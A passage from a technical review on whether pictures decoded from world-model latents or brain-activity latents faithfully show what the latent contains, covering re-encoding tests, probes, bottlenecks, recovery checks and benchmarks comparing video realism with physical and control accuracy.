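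Even a share of 100% would not prove that the latent records the real colour, because a decoder could tie colour to something else, such as the cup's position. Checking this requires changing only the real cup's colour and seeing whether the decoded cup changes too. If the decoder and the noise stay the same, any consistent change must come through the latent. Bordes and colleagues did something close to this when they altered photographs, as did Assran and colleagues when they opened and closed the gripper. Their strongest findings rest on these interventions, which work with either kind of decoder.

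### When the samples differ

The other half of the rule, that whatever varies is missing from the latent, is also unreliable. Bordes and colleagues compared RCDM with IC-GAN, an adversarial generator that does take random noise, using latents from the same encoder. IC-GAN's samples varied more. IC-GAN learns to produce images from a neighbourhood of up to 50 similar training images, while RCDM learns to reproduce the one image that the latent came from. Applying the rule to both models' samples would lead to different conclusions about what the same latent contained.

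A decoder may also fail to use information that is in the latent. RCDM poorly reconstructed Cityscapes segmentation masks, which use flat areas of colour to mark roads, cars and other parts of a street. Bordes and colleagues kept the same encoder, trained only on ImageNet, and trained a new decoder on the masks. The new decoder reproduced them almost exactly, so they concluded that the first decoder was the main cause of the poor reconstructions.

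The conclusion is convincing, although the new decoder had also learned what street masks usually look like and so could put the road at the bottom without using the latent. But a nearly exact match also requires details of the particular street, which only the latent could provide.

Predicted latents in a rollout also differ somewhat from those the decoder was trained on. If the cup's handle changes direction from sample to sample, the predictor may have left that information out of the latent, or the decoder may be unable to use the form in which the predictor encoded it. A probe, a small network trained to read one property directly from the latent, can help distinguish the two. If a probe can read the handle's direction on unseen examples, the latent contains that information even if the decoded images vary.

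### Encoding the picture again

Bordes and colleagues argued that their samples were faithful because they encoded back to almost the same latent. For each sample, they ranked the 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set by how close their latents were to the sample's, with 1 being the closest. The original photograph's mean rank was between 1.00 and 1.16 for four self-supervised encoders and 5.65 for the encoder trained on labels. Samples were also closer to the original latent than any photograph in the training set was.

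This re-encoding test can catch a decoder that ignores its latent, but it can't catch an invention that the encoder ignores. If an encoder gives red and blue cups the same latent, a decoder can draw either colour and pass perfectly. In symbols, the test checks that

E(D(z, ε)) ≈ z

where E is the encoder, D is the decoder, z is the latent and ε is the decoder's noise. Every image with the latent z satisfies this condition, however much the images differ from one another. The parrot's vehicles would probably have passed too, because the encoder recorded little besides colour and texture. The less an encoder records, the more a decoder can invent without failing the test.

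The ranking is also a lenient measure. ImageNet photographs show very different things, so a sample can be closer to its original than to every other photograph and still have the object in a slightly wrong place. Frames from one robot recording are much more alike, so ranking a decoded frame against its neighbours in the same recording would be a stricter test of whether an object, such as a cup, is in the right position.

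Ranks for different encoders aren't directly comparable either. Bordes and colleagues suggest that the encoder trained on labels scored worse because it gives images of the same class similar latents, so a small error is enough to change which photograph is closest. If so, the poor rank reflects how crowded the latents are more than how much the decoder invented. The test can also raise a false alarm when a decoded picture looks right but encodes to a quite different latent. This could happen because a change invisible to people can have a large effect on a latent, as the dog that turned into a lion shows.

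Re-encoding may be more useful for predicted latents. Bordes and colleagues mixed the latents of two photographs and found that RCDM produced interpretable images from the mixtures. This was evidence that RCDM had not simply memorised its training images. In a rollout, however, RCDM could turn a latent halfway between two possible futures into one convincing scene. If no real scene has that latent, encoding the picture again should give a different one. Experiments would need to test whether a larger difference between the two latents also indicates a less accurate rollout.

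### What blur can mean

A regression decoder avoids crisp guesses of this kind, but its blur can have several causes. Suppose the position of a cup's edge is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The average of all the possible images then has a transition from cup to background about 13 pixels wide, measured from 10% to 90%. The position could be uncertain because the encoder stored it imprecisely or because the past did not determine the future. A decoder too weak to draw sharp edges could also produce the same transition from a latent that recorded the position exactly.

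Decoding latents of real frames helps to separate these causes, as does training a larger regression decoder and testing it on unseen frames.

| Cause of the blur | Pictures from latents of real frames | Rollout pictures with a larger regression decoder |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder left the detail out | Blurred | Still blurred |
| The predictor could not determine the detail | Sharp | Still blurred |
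| The decoder is too weak | Blurred | Sharper |

Blur in a rollout can have several causes at once, so it can't be used to measure the predictor's uncertainty without further testing. A decoder might blur a predicted latent because the latent is unfamiliar, even if the predictor is not uncertain in any useful sense. V-JEPA's loss, like RoboJEPA's, favours a median latent, and there is no reason to expect a decoder trained on real frames to turn that latent into the average of the possible pictures.

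Assran and colleagues attribute some of the blur in V-JEPA 2's backgrounds to their decoder's low capacity. The backgrounds are blurred even in pictures decoded from latents of real frames, so the main cause is the encoder or the decoder rather than the predictor. "Low capacity" is relative, since the decoder uses a standard design with about 300 million parameters, roughly as many as the predictor. Training a larger decoder on the same latents would show how much of the blur the extra capacity could remove.

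The results in *LePlanner* support its caution about the blur from its rough PushT decoder. The controller works from latents of recent frames and a goal image, along with recent actions. It reached the goal in 88% to 94% of PushT trials, depending on how often it replanned. The goal in PushT is normally a position and an angle for the block, so the latents must contain a good deal about both. The roughness of the decoded pictures therefore probably doesn't mean that the latents lack this information.

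### A block in the wrong place

Plain decoders can also invent objects. In *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model*, Hegde, Popov and colleagues (2026) describe LeWAM, a robot model that predicts both actions and future latents. They added moving distractors to the training scenes so that the latents, which have 384 numbers per frame, would ignore things that don't affect the task. The distractors were a dot and a sliding bar in PushT, and two wobbling grey boxes in a set of simulated robot-arm tasks.

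Hegde and colleagues trained LeWAM, froze it, and then trained a plain convolutional decoder on its latents. In decoded rollouts of Lift, a task in which the arm lifts an object, the grey boxes were missing or in the wrong place. They believe the misplaced boxes are "an artifact of the decoder hallucinating".

Their linear probes support this explanation. On unseen Lift recordings, the probes explained none of the variation in the distractor boxes' state from LeWAM's latents, but 86% of it from the latents of a comparison model trained to reconstruct images. Linear probes can therefore recover the boxes' state when a latent records it in a suitable form. Every training scene contained two boxes, so the decoder could learn to draw them without any information from the latent.

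But this doesn't explain why the decoder drew a box in a definite place. An ideal regression decoder with no information about a box's position would draw a faint smear over all the places it could be. The probe results suggest a possible reason. The Lift probe had an error of 1.20, on a scale where always predicting the average gives about 1. It had apparently learned chance links between the latents and the boxes' positions in the training recordings, and these links didn't hold in new recordings. A decoder trained on the same few demonstrations, 200 per task before some were set aside for testing, could make the same mistake and draw a box where one had stood in a similar training frame. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would mean that a regression decoder's blur is a dependable warning only when the decoder has enough training data to learn which details it can't predict from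 the latent.

Probes can also miss information. In Lift, a linear probe explained only 42% of the variation in the state of the robot and object, although LeWAM's policy succeeded in 94% of trials using the same latents. The policy may have used some information stored in a form that a linear probe can't read. The boxes' positions could be stored that way too, so the evidence that LeWAM ignores them is good but not conclusive.

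In PushT, the dot and the bar almost disappeared from the imagined frames. On its own, this would be weak evidence that the latents had dropped them, because omitting something that covers few pixels adds little to a regression decoder's loss. The probes again found almost no information about them, and the two results together are more convincing than either alone. The T-shaped block appeared in the right place, but its rotation was blurred. The rotation was also blurred in frames that the encoder had seen, so the predictor was probably not the main cause.

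### From pictures to the causes of failure

*Valdi*'s claim that its decoded futures are faithful depends on matching each decoder to the model it will inspect. Matching helped in the Cityscapes experiment, where a decoder trained on the right kind of image could use information that another decoder had missed. However, matching also gives the decoder a better prior for the scenes it decodes, so more of its guesses will happen to be correct. The claim is justified for a property like the cup's position if the decoded cup moves whenever the real one does, but it doesn't extend to properties that nobody has varied, such as the cup's colour.

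Researchers may also use decoded pictures to explain why a robot fails. If the pictures show the cup in the right place and the robot still misses it, they may conclude that the latents are good and the controller is at fault. This reasoning is partly sound. If a decoder places the cup correctly in many unseen frames, and the cup's position varies and can't be guessed from the rest of the scene, then the latents contain its position, so missing position information isn't the cause of the failure.

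Planning can fail even when the decoded image is accurate and the controller is not at fault, because the latent may store the information in a form that is little use for planning. Many planners that use world-model latents prefer actions whose predicted latent is close to the latent of the goal. Suppose one number in the latent stores the cup's position on a scale from 0 to 0.1, and another stores the brightness of the room on a scale from 0 to 10. A decoder can learn to read the first number and draw the cup in the right place. But moving the cup across the whole table changes the squared distance between the latents by at most 0.01, while a change in brightness can alter it by up to 100. The planner may then choose actions that affect the lighting, for example by casting a shadow, instead of moving the cup.

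Decoded pictures may also come from easier conditions than the planner faces. Hegde and colleagues decoded LeWAM rollouts that used actions from recorded demonstrations. When a planner searched freely over actions, success fell to 3–8% for all the world models they tested. They attribute this to planners finding actions for which the predictor is wrong. Restricting the search to actions that LeWAM's own policy might produce raised its average performance above that of the policy alone. A convincing rollout of a demonstration is therefore little evidence that the predictor is accurate for the unusual actions a planner might choose. To investigate such a failure, researchers would need to decode the rollout of the failed plan and compare it with what happened when the robot carried it out.

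## How little information a realistic picture needs: tests on images reconstructed from brain activity

Neuroscientists also use diffusion models to turn an internal state into a picture, and some have measured how much of the picture depends on that state. A volunteer looks at a photograph while an fMRI scanner records activity in thousands of small blocks of brain tissue, called voxels. Kamitani, Tanaka and Shirakawa (2025), in *Visual Image Reconstruction from Brain Activity via Latent Representation*, describe the two steps that usually come next. A *translator*, often a linear regression, maps the voxel readings to the latent that an image model would compute for the photograph. A *generator*, often a pretrained diffusion model, then turns that latent into a picture, as a decoder does for a world model.

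This arrangement allows unusually clean controls because researchers know the true photograph and can replace the input to either step. They can feed meaningless brain data into the pipeline to see what it produces without a signal, or give the generator the photograph's true latent to see what it would produce if the translator were perfect.

### Test images that resemble the training images

*Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) re-examines two methods known for producing realistic pictures, Takagi and Nishimoto's StableDiffusionReconstruction and Ozcelik and VanRullen's Brain-Diffuser. Both decode a rough picture from the brain data, then pass it to a diffusion model together with decoded CLIP features. CLIP is a network that represents images and captions in a shared space, so its features mainly describe what a scene is about. The paper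 compares these methods with iCNN, an older method that searches for an image whose features in an image classifier match those decoded from the brain.

Both diffusion methods were developed using the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), which has up to 30,000 brain samples from each of eight people. Shirakawa and colleagues plotted the caption features of the NSD photographs and found about 40 clusters, each describable in one word, such as "giraffe" or "tennis". Training and test photographs fell into the same clusters, and the closest training photographs often had a similar layout. A translator could therefore do well by identifying only the cluster, since the generator could then produce a typical image for it, such as a typical giraffe.

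They then trained the methods on Deeprecon, a dataset whose test images include simple artificial shapes and photographs from categories absent from its training set. The diffusion methods still produced realistic pictures, even when the original was a plain geometric shape, but their pictures resembled the originals much less. iCNN's pictures resembled the originals in both datasets.

The comparison is somewhat uneven because Deeprecon has only about 8,000 brain samples per person, and Kamitani's laboratory, where most of the team works, developed both Deeprecon and iCNN. A second experiment within NSD avoids these problems. Shirakawa and colleagues removed one cluster at a time from the training data and tested the translator on photographs from that cluster. A control translator had the same number of training samples but kept the cluster. When the cluster was removed, the accuracy of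 identifying it from the decoded CLIP features was often 0%, while guessing among the 40 clusters would be right 2.5% of the time. The translator was assigning new scenes to clusters in its training data.

Even with the usual training data, the decoded CLIP features rarely identified the test photograph. Shirakawa and colleagues checked whether the decoded features were closer to that photograph's true features than to those of any of 8,859 training photographs. Brain-Diffuser's CLIP features passed almost 0% of the time, while iCNN's features did moderately well. The test is hard when the training set contains near-duplicates, but both methods were tested against the same training photographs.

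### How a high score can hide this

Many published evaluations use an easier test, *pairwise identification*, which checks whether a reconstruction is closer to the true image than to one other test image. Suppose the test set has k equally common categories, and a method can't distinguish images within a category but picks the right one of two categories with probability q. Its expected accuracy is

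0.5/k + (1 − 1/k) · q

If q is 1, the accuracy is 75% with two categories, 95% with ten and almost 99% with 40. A method that recognised only the category, such as "giraffe", could therefore score almost perfectly without decoding anything about the particular giraffe. In the experiment with removed clusters, pairwise accuracy often stayed above chance even when the translator failed to identify the cluster. *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI* (2026) also warns that such scores can beat chance when the tested concept is missing from the picture.

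### Convincing pictures from shuffled brain data

Takagi and Nishimoto generated five pictures for each test photograph and showed the one most similar to the photograph, as measured by image-recognition networks. Shirakawa and colleagues repeated this procedure with meaningless brain data. They shuffled each voxel's readings independently among the test photographs, so each voxel kept its usual range of values but the combined pattern no longer corresponded to any photograph. Choosing the best of five still gave convincing pictures, even when both the rough picture and the CLIP features came from shuffled data.

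The selection step compares the pictures with the true photograph, so it brings in information that the brain data lack. If the pipeline's pictures were spread evenly over 40 kinds of scene, five independent pictures would include the right kind for about 12% of photographs. A test set of 1,000 photographs would then provide about 120 candidates for a figure. Shirakawa and colleagues show examples rather than a success rate, so their test shows that convincing pictures are easy to find without a signal, but not that real brain data contribute nothing. A developer who decoded a rollout five times and published the video closest to what happened would be making the same mistake.

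### What the generator does with perfect input

Shirakawa and colleagues ran what they call a recovery check, in which they gave each generator the photograph's true features instead of features translated from brain activity. The diffusion methods produced the right kind of scene, but it did not look like the original. In Brain-Diffuser, the features used for the rough picture were enough to reproduce the photograph closely, but pictures generated from the CLIP features differed substantially from it. Even a perfect translator could not have made these pipelines accurate, because the features that guided the final picture lacked the details.

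iCNN came close to the original image in this check. Its features come from VGG19, a classifier with 19 layers, and Shirakawa and colleagues could recover images reasonably well from about the 11th layer by adjusting pixels alone. With a generator trained on natural images they could go as deep as the 15th layer, although at that depth some of the detail may come from the generator's prior. Features from deep in a network can therefore keep much of an image's appearance, and the recovery check measures how much for a given latent and decoder.

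### Output dimension collapse

The translator also limits what the generator can draw. Ridge regression, a common choice of translator, predicts every latent as a weighted sum of the latents in its training set:

ẑ = m₁z₁ + m₂z₂ + … + m_N z_N

The brain data determine the weights m, but they can't add anything absent from the training latents z₁ to z_N. Suppose a latent records a cup's colour as amounts of red, green and blue, and the training set contains only pure red and pure blue cups. The green value is then zero in every prediction. Even if someone looked at a green cup in a perfect scanner, the translator would output some mixture of red and blue, which a strong generator could turn into a sharp image of a cup.

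Shirakawa and colleagues call this *output dimension collapse* and attribute it in NSD to the small number of clusters. In simulations with few training clusters, a linear translator never identified examples from a new cluster. With enough clusters, it identified them as reliably as examples from the training clusters. The amount of training data stayed the same, so the improvement came from variety. The number of clusters needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions in the latent. That is a demanding requirement, but far less demanding than filling the whole space with examples.

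Otsuka, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse*, showed that a small dataset can cause the same problem without any clusters. Deeprecon has 1,200 training images, and the latents in their experiment have about a million numbers. The translator's predictions can therefore vary in at most 1,200 directions. The best possible prediction is the point within those directions closest to the true latent, and no choice of weights can remove the remaining error.

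When Otsuka and colleagues replaced iCNN's usual translator with ridge regression, this unavoidable error made up 70% of the total error for natural photographs and 40% for artificial shapes. Pictures made from the best possible predictions were about as blurred as those made from real brain data, so better scans would have improved them little. Sparse regression, which selects different voxels for each number in the latent, does not have this limit. But it reduced the error only modestly, and the researchers conclude that further progress requires less noisy measurements.

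### BrainBits: narrowing the channel

In *BrainBits*, Mayo, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the brain signal a pipeline needs to reach its usual score. They inserted a *bottleneck*, a linear map that compresses the voxel readings to L numbers, and trained it together with a second map from those numbers to the generator's latents. They increased L and recorded how the scores changed. Brain-Diffuser normally receives about 14,000 voxel readings, so a bottleneck of 50 numbers shrinks its input by a factor of nearly 300.

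They also measured a *floor* and a *ceiling*. For the floor, they trained the pipeline on random numbers instead of brain data, so its pictures reflected only what it had learned about typical photographs. For the ceiling, they gave the generator the true latents, as in the recovery check. The table shows approximate results for Brain-Diffuser. DreamSim and CLIP compare images by neural-network features, and SSIM compares local structure.

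| Measure of similarity to the photograph | Floor | Ceiling | Share of the full method's score with 50 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 0.15 | 0.75 | 75% |
| CLIP | 0.48 | 0.88 | 95% |
| SSIM | 0.15 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Pixel correlation | 0.05 | 0.70 | 89% |

The 50 numbers were also partly redundant. About 16 independent directions captured 95% of their variation, compared with about 2,257 for the original voxel readings. As the bottleneck grew, the scores for Takagi and Nishimoto's method followed a similar trend.

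The last column overstates the bottleneck's performance because its figures include the score that random input achieves. If the full method had a CLIP score of 0.70, a bottlenecked version with 95% of that would score 0.665. Random input alone scores 0.48, so the bottleneck would preserve 84% of the gain from the brain data. DreamSim fell by a quarter, so the bottleneck did remove information that affects that measure.

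BrainBits limits how many independent quantities reach the generator, not how many bits, so fifty numbers can carry more information than they seem to. Picking one photograph out of 8,860 takes only about 13 bits, and a single number stored at ordinary computer precision has 32. If the curve levels off at 50, the scans may contain little more usable information, or the pipeline may not be using what they contain.

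To find out what the bottleneck kept, Mayo and colleagues trained small models to read image properties from it. Even very small bottlenecks kept brightness, contrast and edge strength, and larger ones added little information about these properties. Information about the class of the largest object kept increasing as the bottleneck grew. A sharp picture can come from little more than brightness, rough structure and a hint of the category, so a sharp giraffe doesn't show that the pipeline decoded the animal's outline or the pattern of its coat.

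### Evidence that the brain signal still contributes

Despite these results, the brain data may still contribute to the reconstructions. *Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026), a review of methods for reconstructing imagined pictures, compiles results from two studies with a stricter control. People chose which of two reconstructions matched an image. The same pipeline made both, one from the matching brain data and the other from different brain data, so realism gave neither an advantage. Chance accuracy was 50%.

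| Method | Shapes, seen | Scenes, seen | Shapes, imagined | Scenes, imagined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | 81% | 88% | 74% | 83% |
| MindEye1 | 79% | 89% | 71% | 82% |
| MindEye2 | 76% | 91% | 50% | 65% |
| Brain-Diffuser | 72% | 88% | 68% | 83% |
| iCNN | 76% | 73% | 67% | 70% |
| Takagi and Nishimoto | 49% | 50% | 57% | 48% |

Five of the six methods, including Brain-Diffuser, beat chance overall, so their pictures depend on what the person saw or imagined. The exception was Takagi and Nishimoto's method. But there were only six shapes and six scenes, and a method could often succeed by getting just the category right. The table doesn't show whether Brain-Diffuser could distinguish two similar scenes.

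Zhang and colleagues propose a measure that would. It compares the score from the correct brain data with the score the same pipeline gets from mismatched data:

Λ = average score with matching data − average score with mismatched data

Zhang and colleagues calculate Λ twice, once with data from any other image and once with data from a different image in the same category. Suppose a method scores 0.80 with the matching data, 0.50 with data from any other image and 0.76 with data from the same category. Λ is then 0.30 and 0.04 respectively, so the signal mostly contributes the category. Zhang and colleagues have not yet validated the measure on independent data, and they caution that even a positive value within a category is not proof of every detail in the picture.

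None of the six methods did well on every control. iCNN came closest. It passed the recovery check, its reconstructions followed images unlike its training set, and they beat distractors from its own pipeline. But its score depends heavily on who or what does the comparing. For seen images, people matched 75% correctly, while an automated comparison based on CLIP features scored 49%.

### How the field has responded

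A review by Kamitani and two colleagues repeats the warning that recent generative methods tend to produce spurious pictures, but all three also worked on *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*. *MEIcoder* (2025), which reconstructs images from the activity of individual neurons, reports its own tests, in which earlier generative methods hallucinated when given novel images. Other researchers treat learned priors as a benefit. *Naturalistic stimulus reconstruction from fMRI*, an introduction to the field, explains that they improved reconstructions by supplying plausible detail that the brain signal doesn't fully specify.

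Some newer work tests decoders on unfamiliar content or trains them to handle it. *Towards Interpretable Visual Decoding with Attention to Brain Representations* (2025) tests its method on imagined pictures and on a dataset whose test categories differ from the training ones. *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI* removes a concept from the training data, then uses a model of the brain's responses to generate artificial scans for it. Adding these scans improved reconstructions of the missing concept, which fits the idea that gaps in the training data caused part of the failure.

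Reporting has changed less. Zhang and colleagues checked ten studies of imagined pictures, some older than the criticism, against a ten-item checklist. Only one study fully reported a control with mismatched or permuted data, and five did so partly. None reported a recovery check or an analysis of overlap between the training and test images.

Reporting only the best results also remains a concern. Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research*, reanalysed a 2024 study by Koide-Majima, Nishimoto and Majima. That study had reported a large advance in reconstructing imagined pictures, with pairwise accuracy of 75.6% on natural images compared with 50.4% for iCNN, but it scored each method with that method's own measure of similarity. According to Zhang and colleagues, the reanalysis raised concerns about selective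 reporting across several runs and about circular evaluation.

### What carries over to world models

The exact numbers don't apply to world models. fMRI readings are noisy, and Otsuka and colleagues put the variation between repeated viewings at about five times the signal. A world-model encoder has no scanner noise, and its latents can be far denser, as RoboJEPA's are. Its decoder may therefore need to invent much less detail than Brain-Diffuser does.

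Output dimension collapse may also be milder in world models, because their predictors are usually nonlinear networks trained on many more examples and don't have to output weighted sums of training latents. However, Shirakawa and colleagues suspect that flexible nonlinear models could be even more prone to collapse, though they simulated only linear ones. The risk seems greatest with small datasets, such as the 200 demonstrations per task on which Hegde and colleagues trained LeWAM.

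Shirakawa and colleagues found that many test frames in an older dataset of films were nearly identical to training frames, probably because neighbouring frames had been divided between the training and test sets. Robot recordings would have the same problem if developers split them frame by frame. A decoder could then look faithful because its training data included nearly identical frames, such as ones showing almost the same cup in the same place.

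Researchers usually train brain decoders on data from people looking at images, then apply them to data from people imagining images. Post-hoc decoders are similarly trained on latents encoded from real frames, then applied to latents predicted in rollouts. MindEye2 had the highest score on seen scenes but fell to chance on imagined shapes, so the decoder that best reproduces real frames may not be the best one for viewing predictions.

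World-model researchers can run these controls much more easily than neuroscientists, who need a volunteer's time for every brain scan. An encoder can process as many frames as needed, including pairs that differ only in a cup's colour. *Mind the Gap* already decodes the latent of the real future frame, which provides a ceiling for the rollout.

Measuring a floor for the similarity score would require decoding mismatched latents, for example from another moment in the same recording. The floor could be high for a robot with a fixed camera, because the same table fills most of every frame. If a decoded rollout has a similarity of 0.90 to the real video and a mismatched one from the same recording has 0.86, only 0.04 of the score depends on having the right latents. Scoring just the region around the cup would give a more useful comparison.

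Mayo and colleagues tested only brain decoders, but researchers could put a similar bottleneck between a world model's latents and its decoder. They would compress the latents to L numbers per frame, retrain the decoder for each L and plot its scores between the floor and the ceiling. If RoboJEPA's pictures scored as well with 50 numbers per frame as with all 499,200, the usual scores would be poor evidence that the pictures showed the rest of the latent. If the cup's position became accurate only at 5,000 numbers, at least that detail would depend on much more of the latent. Measuring the cup's colour and the grain of the table separately would show which details depend on the latent and which the decoder can supply convincingly without it.

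## Whether better-looking rollouts are more accurate

The brain-imaging results show that a convincing picture can come from very little information. Realism might still be a useful guide to accuracy in practice, if the developers with the best predictors also tend to produce the most realistic video. Checking this requires scoring realism and accuracy separately.

Accuracy is harder to score than appearance. A traditional simulator can give the exact position of a cup, but most world models output only video or latents. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 200 papers on world models, and only 6 of the 163 that built a system gave users a way to query the state or physical properties of objects. Researchers therefore usually compare generated video with a recording, or test whether a robot can use the predictions.

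### Realism and physics in generated video

Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, compared generated videos with filmed experiments. Their benchmark, Physics-IQ, covers 66 events, such as a chain of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. They filmed two eight-second takes of each event from three angles. A video model receives either the first three seconds or a single frame, usually with a text description, and generates the remaining five seconds.

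Three of the benchmark's four measures use the pixels that change from frame to frame. They check whether movement happens in the right place, at the right time and in the right amount. The fourth is mean squared pixel error. Dominoes never fall in exactly the same way twice, so a video gets a combined score of 100 if it matches the recording as well as a second real take does. Pixel error lowers the tested models' scores by at most about three points, so the combined score mainly reflects movement.

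To measure realism, Motamed and colleagues showed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model that can analyse video, a real and a generated clip of the same event and asked which was generated. An accuracy of 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart. These are the results for four of the eight models:

| Model | Physics-IQ score | How often Gemini spotted the generated video |
|---|---|---|
| VideoPoet, given several frames | 29.5 | 77.3% |
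| Lumiere, given several frames | 23.0 | 86.9% |
| Runway Gen 3 | 22.8 | 74.8% |
| Sora | 10.0 | 55.6% |

Across all eight models, the correlation between realism and the physics score was −0.46, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.249). With so few models, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about −0.88 to 0.36. The data count against a strong positive relationship but are compatible with a moderate positive one. Sora strongly influences the result because it was by far the most realistic model and had the lowest physics score. Its score was low partly because it tended to cut to another view despite instructions to keep the camera still. The benchmark shows that a realistic video can be physically wrong, but it is weak evidence that realism and accuracy are unrelated.

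In one experiment, a burning match is lowered into a glass of water and goes out. In the video Runway Gen 3 generated, a candle appeared as the flame touched the water, and the match lit it. Every frame looked realistic. In an early trial, Lumiere received a video of a red pool table and immediately turned the table green, the more common colour.

The physics score has its own errors. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) audited the benchmark with advice from two of its creators. They found unclear prompts for 69 of the 198 test videos and movement unrelated to the experiment in 59. They corrected both and changed how the score combines its parts. These changes reversed the ranking of four of the 15 pairs among six newer models. Clearer prompts helped Sora 2 the most, largely by reducing unwanted camera movement, so the original Sora's score may also have understated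 its ability to model physics.

A prompt can also affect what a model invents. Given the original description of a motionless rubber duck on a table, the video model Wan 2.2 generated a hand that touched the duck. To discourage such additions, Rädsch and colleagues added a line to every prompt stating that the scene contains only the described setup and actions.

These benchmarks test each video generator as a whole, so they can't show whether the candle or the hand came from an encoder, a predictor or a decoder.

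### A sharper future from the same decoder

Researchers can see what the predictor contributes to realism by keeping the decoder fixed. Sharifullin, Jiang and Chew (2026) did this in *Diffusion Transformer World-Action Model for AV Scene Prediction* with a small driving model that predicts up to eight seconds ahead from one front-camera frame and the car's steering and acceleration. A frozen Stable Diffusion encoder turns the frame into a latent of 4,096 numbers, and the matching frozen decoder turns the predicted latents into images. They used the same predictor architecture for a regression version, which outputs a single best guess, and a diffusion version, which generates a future from random noise.

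They tested both on 150 unseen driving scenes and ran the motion and steering tests on smaller sets. Kernel Inception Distance (KID) measures realism by comparing the neural-network features of a set of real images with those of a set of generated images.

| Measure | Regression predictor | Diffusion predictor |
|---|---|---|
| KID (lower is better) | 0.375 | 0.078 |
| Cosine similarity to the true future | 0.471 | 0.260 |
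| Large-scale motion, as a share of the real amount | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Rank correlation between steering and movement of the scene | −0.18 | 0.81 |

The same decoder produced a blur with unrecognisable vehicles and lane markings from the regression predictor's latents, and recognisable streets with plausible vehicles from the diffusion predictor's latents, so the added detail came from the predictor. A car in one of these pictures may be a guess about the future, but it is in the latent and the decoder shows it faithfully.

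Most of the gain in realism, however, came from a simple correction, in which Sharifullin and colleagues shifted and rescaled each channel of the predicted latents using averages from the training data. Without it, the diffusion predictor had a KID of 0.294, not far below the regression predictor's 0.375. The correction removed a slight colour tint and lowered KID to 0.078, but similarity to the true future rose only from 0.233 to 0.260. A realism score can therefore improve almost fourfold with little change in how well the model predicts the scene. The comparison between the two predictors is also somewhat uneven, because only the diffusion version received the correction.

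The other measures gave mixed results. The diffusion predictor reproduced almost exactly the right amount of frame-to-frame change in fine texture, but less of the scene's large-scale motion than the blurry version did. It responded far better to steering, although the scene moved enough to measure in only 18 of 40 cases.

Choosing by sharpness would have ruled out a third predictor, which had the most realistic motion. It was less than a third the size of the larger model and jumped ahead two seconds at a time, starting each jump from its own last prediction. Its pictures were blurry and got blurrier with each jump, but they contained 1.02 times the real amount of large-scale motion, and the direction of that motion matched reality somewhat better than the larger model's did.

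### Latents for pictures and latents for control

Nilaksh, Jha and colleagues, in *Reconstruction or Semantics?*, varied the latent instead. They trained robot world models on about 60,000 demonstrations, using the same diffusion predictor design with each of six frozen encoders. Three encoders (the Stable Diffusion 3 encoder, VA-VAE and Cosmos) had learned to reproduce images. The other three (V-JEPA 2.1, Web-DINO and SigLIP 2) had learned features that capture the content of a scene, which the paper calls semantic. They also tested compressed versions of the semantic latents, with 96 numbers per image patch instead of more than a thousand.

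They evaluated control in two ways. In the first, an existing robot policy called OpenVLA acted inside each world model, and two vision-language models judged from the generated frames whether it had completed the task. In the second, a planner received the latents from before and after a real movement and searched for the actions that connected them. The action error is the difference between those actions and the robot's real ones. The table gives results for the smallest predictor, with the action error over four steps. Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) compares sets of real and generated videos, and lower is better.

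| Latent | FVD | Image quality | Policy success | Action error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 6.8 | 0.592 | 16.9% | 0.61 |
| VA-VAE | 8.5 | 0.585 | 17.5% | 0.54 |
| Cosmos | 8.2 | 0.558 | 24.4% | 0.66 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 5.5 | 0.578 | 34.4% | 0.42 |
| V-JEPA 2.1, compressed | 5.2 | 0.579 | 36.2% | 0.55 |
| Web-DINO | 6.7 | 0.576 | 21.2% | 0.47 |
| Web-DINO, compressed | 5.5 | 0.574 | 30.0% | 0.53 |
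| SigLIP 2 | 6.9 | 0.566 | 32.5% | 0.52 |
| SigLIP 2, compressed | 6.0 | 0.573 | 33.1% | 0.54 |

Nilaksh and colleagues conclude that visual fidelity is not enough for choosing a world model, but in their results this depends on how fidelity is measured. Across the nine versions, the rank correlation with policy success is about 0.73 for better FVD and about −0.28 for the image-quality score. The second correlation is negative because the two latents with the best-looking images had the lowest success. Nine versions of six encoders are too few for precise estimates, but the two visual scores clearly rank the models differently.

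Comparing compressed with uncompressed latents is a cleaner test, because the encoder stays the same. For all three semantic encoders, the compressed latents gave more realistic video and slightly or substantially higher policy success, but larger action errors. Nilaksh and colleagues suggest that compression makes the latents easier for the diffusion predictor to generate but distorts fine detail about movement. The video could show a robot picking up a cup more convincingly even though the latents represented its arm movement less precisely.

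Policy success is a flawed measure of accuracy because the policy and the judges see only generated pictures. If the decoder draws a cup in the gripper when the latent is unclear, the judges may count a success. An accurate world model would also reproduce the policy's failures, so the policy's success rate in the model should match its rate on a real robot rather than be as high as possible. The tests did not compare these rates. The action error avoids both problems because it comes from real movements and does not involve the decoder.

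With the largest predictor, the Stable Diffusion 3 and Cosmos latents nearly caught up with the semantic latents on policy success. Nilaksh and colleagues attribute this to better pictures, which the policy acts on. However, the two still had larger one-step action errors than every semantic latent.

Models using image-reconstruction latents sometimes invented objects that mattered to the task. Those using semantic latents more often showed the task correctly but got shapes and contact wrong. All the models reproduced the static background well and made most of their mistakes around the objects the robot was handling.

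Nilaksh and colleagues place their study among several benchmarks that measure more than appearance. They summarize World-in-World as prioritizing whether an agent completes its task, and WorldArena as showing a gap between perceptual quality and practical usefulness.

### Familiar walls in an unfamiliar maze

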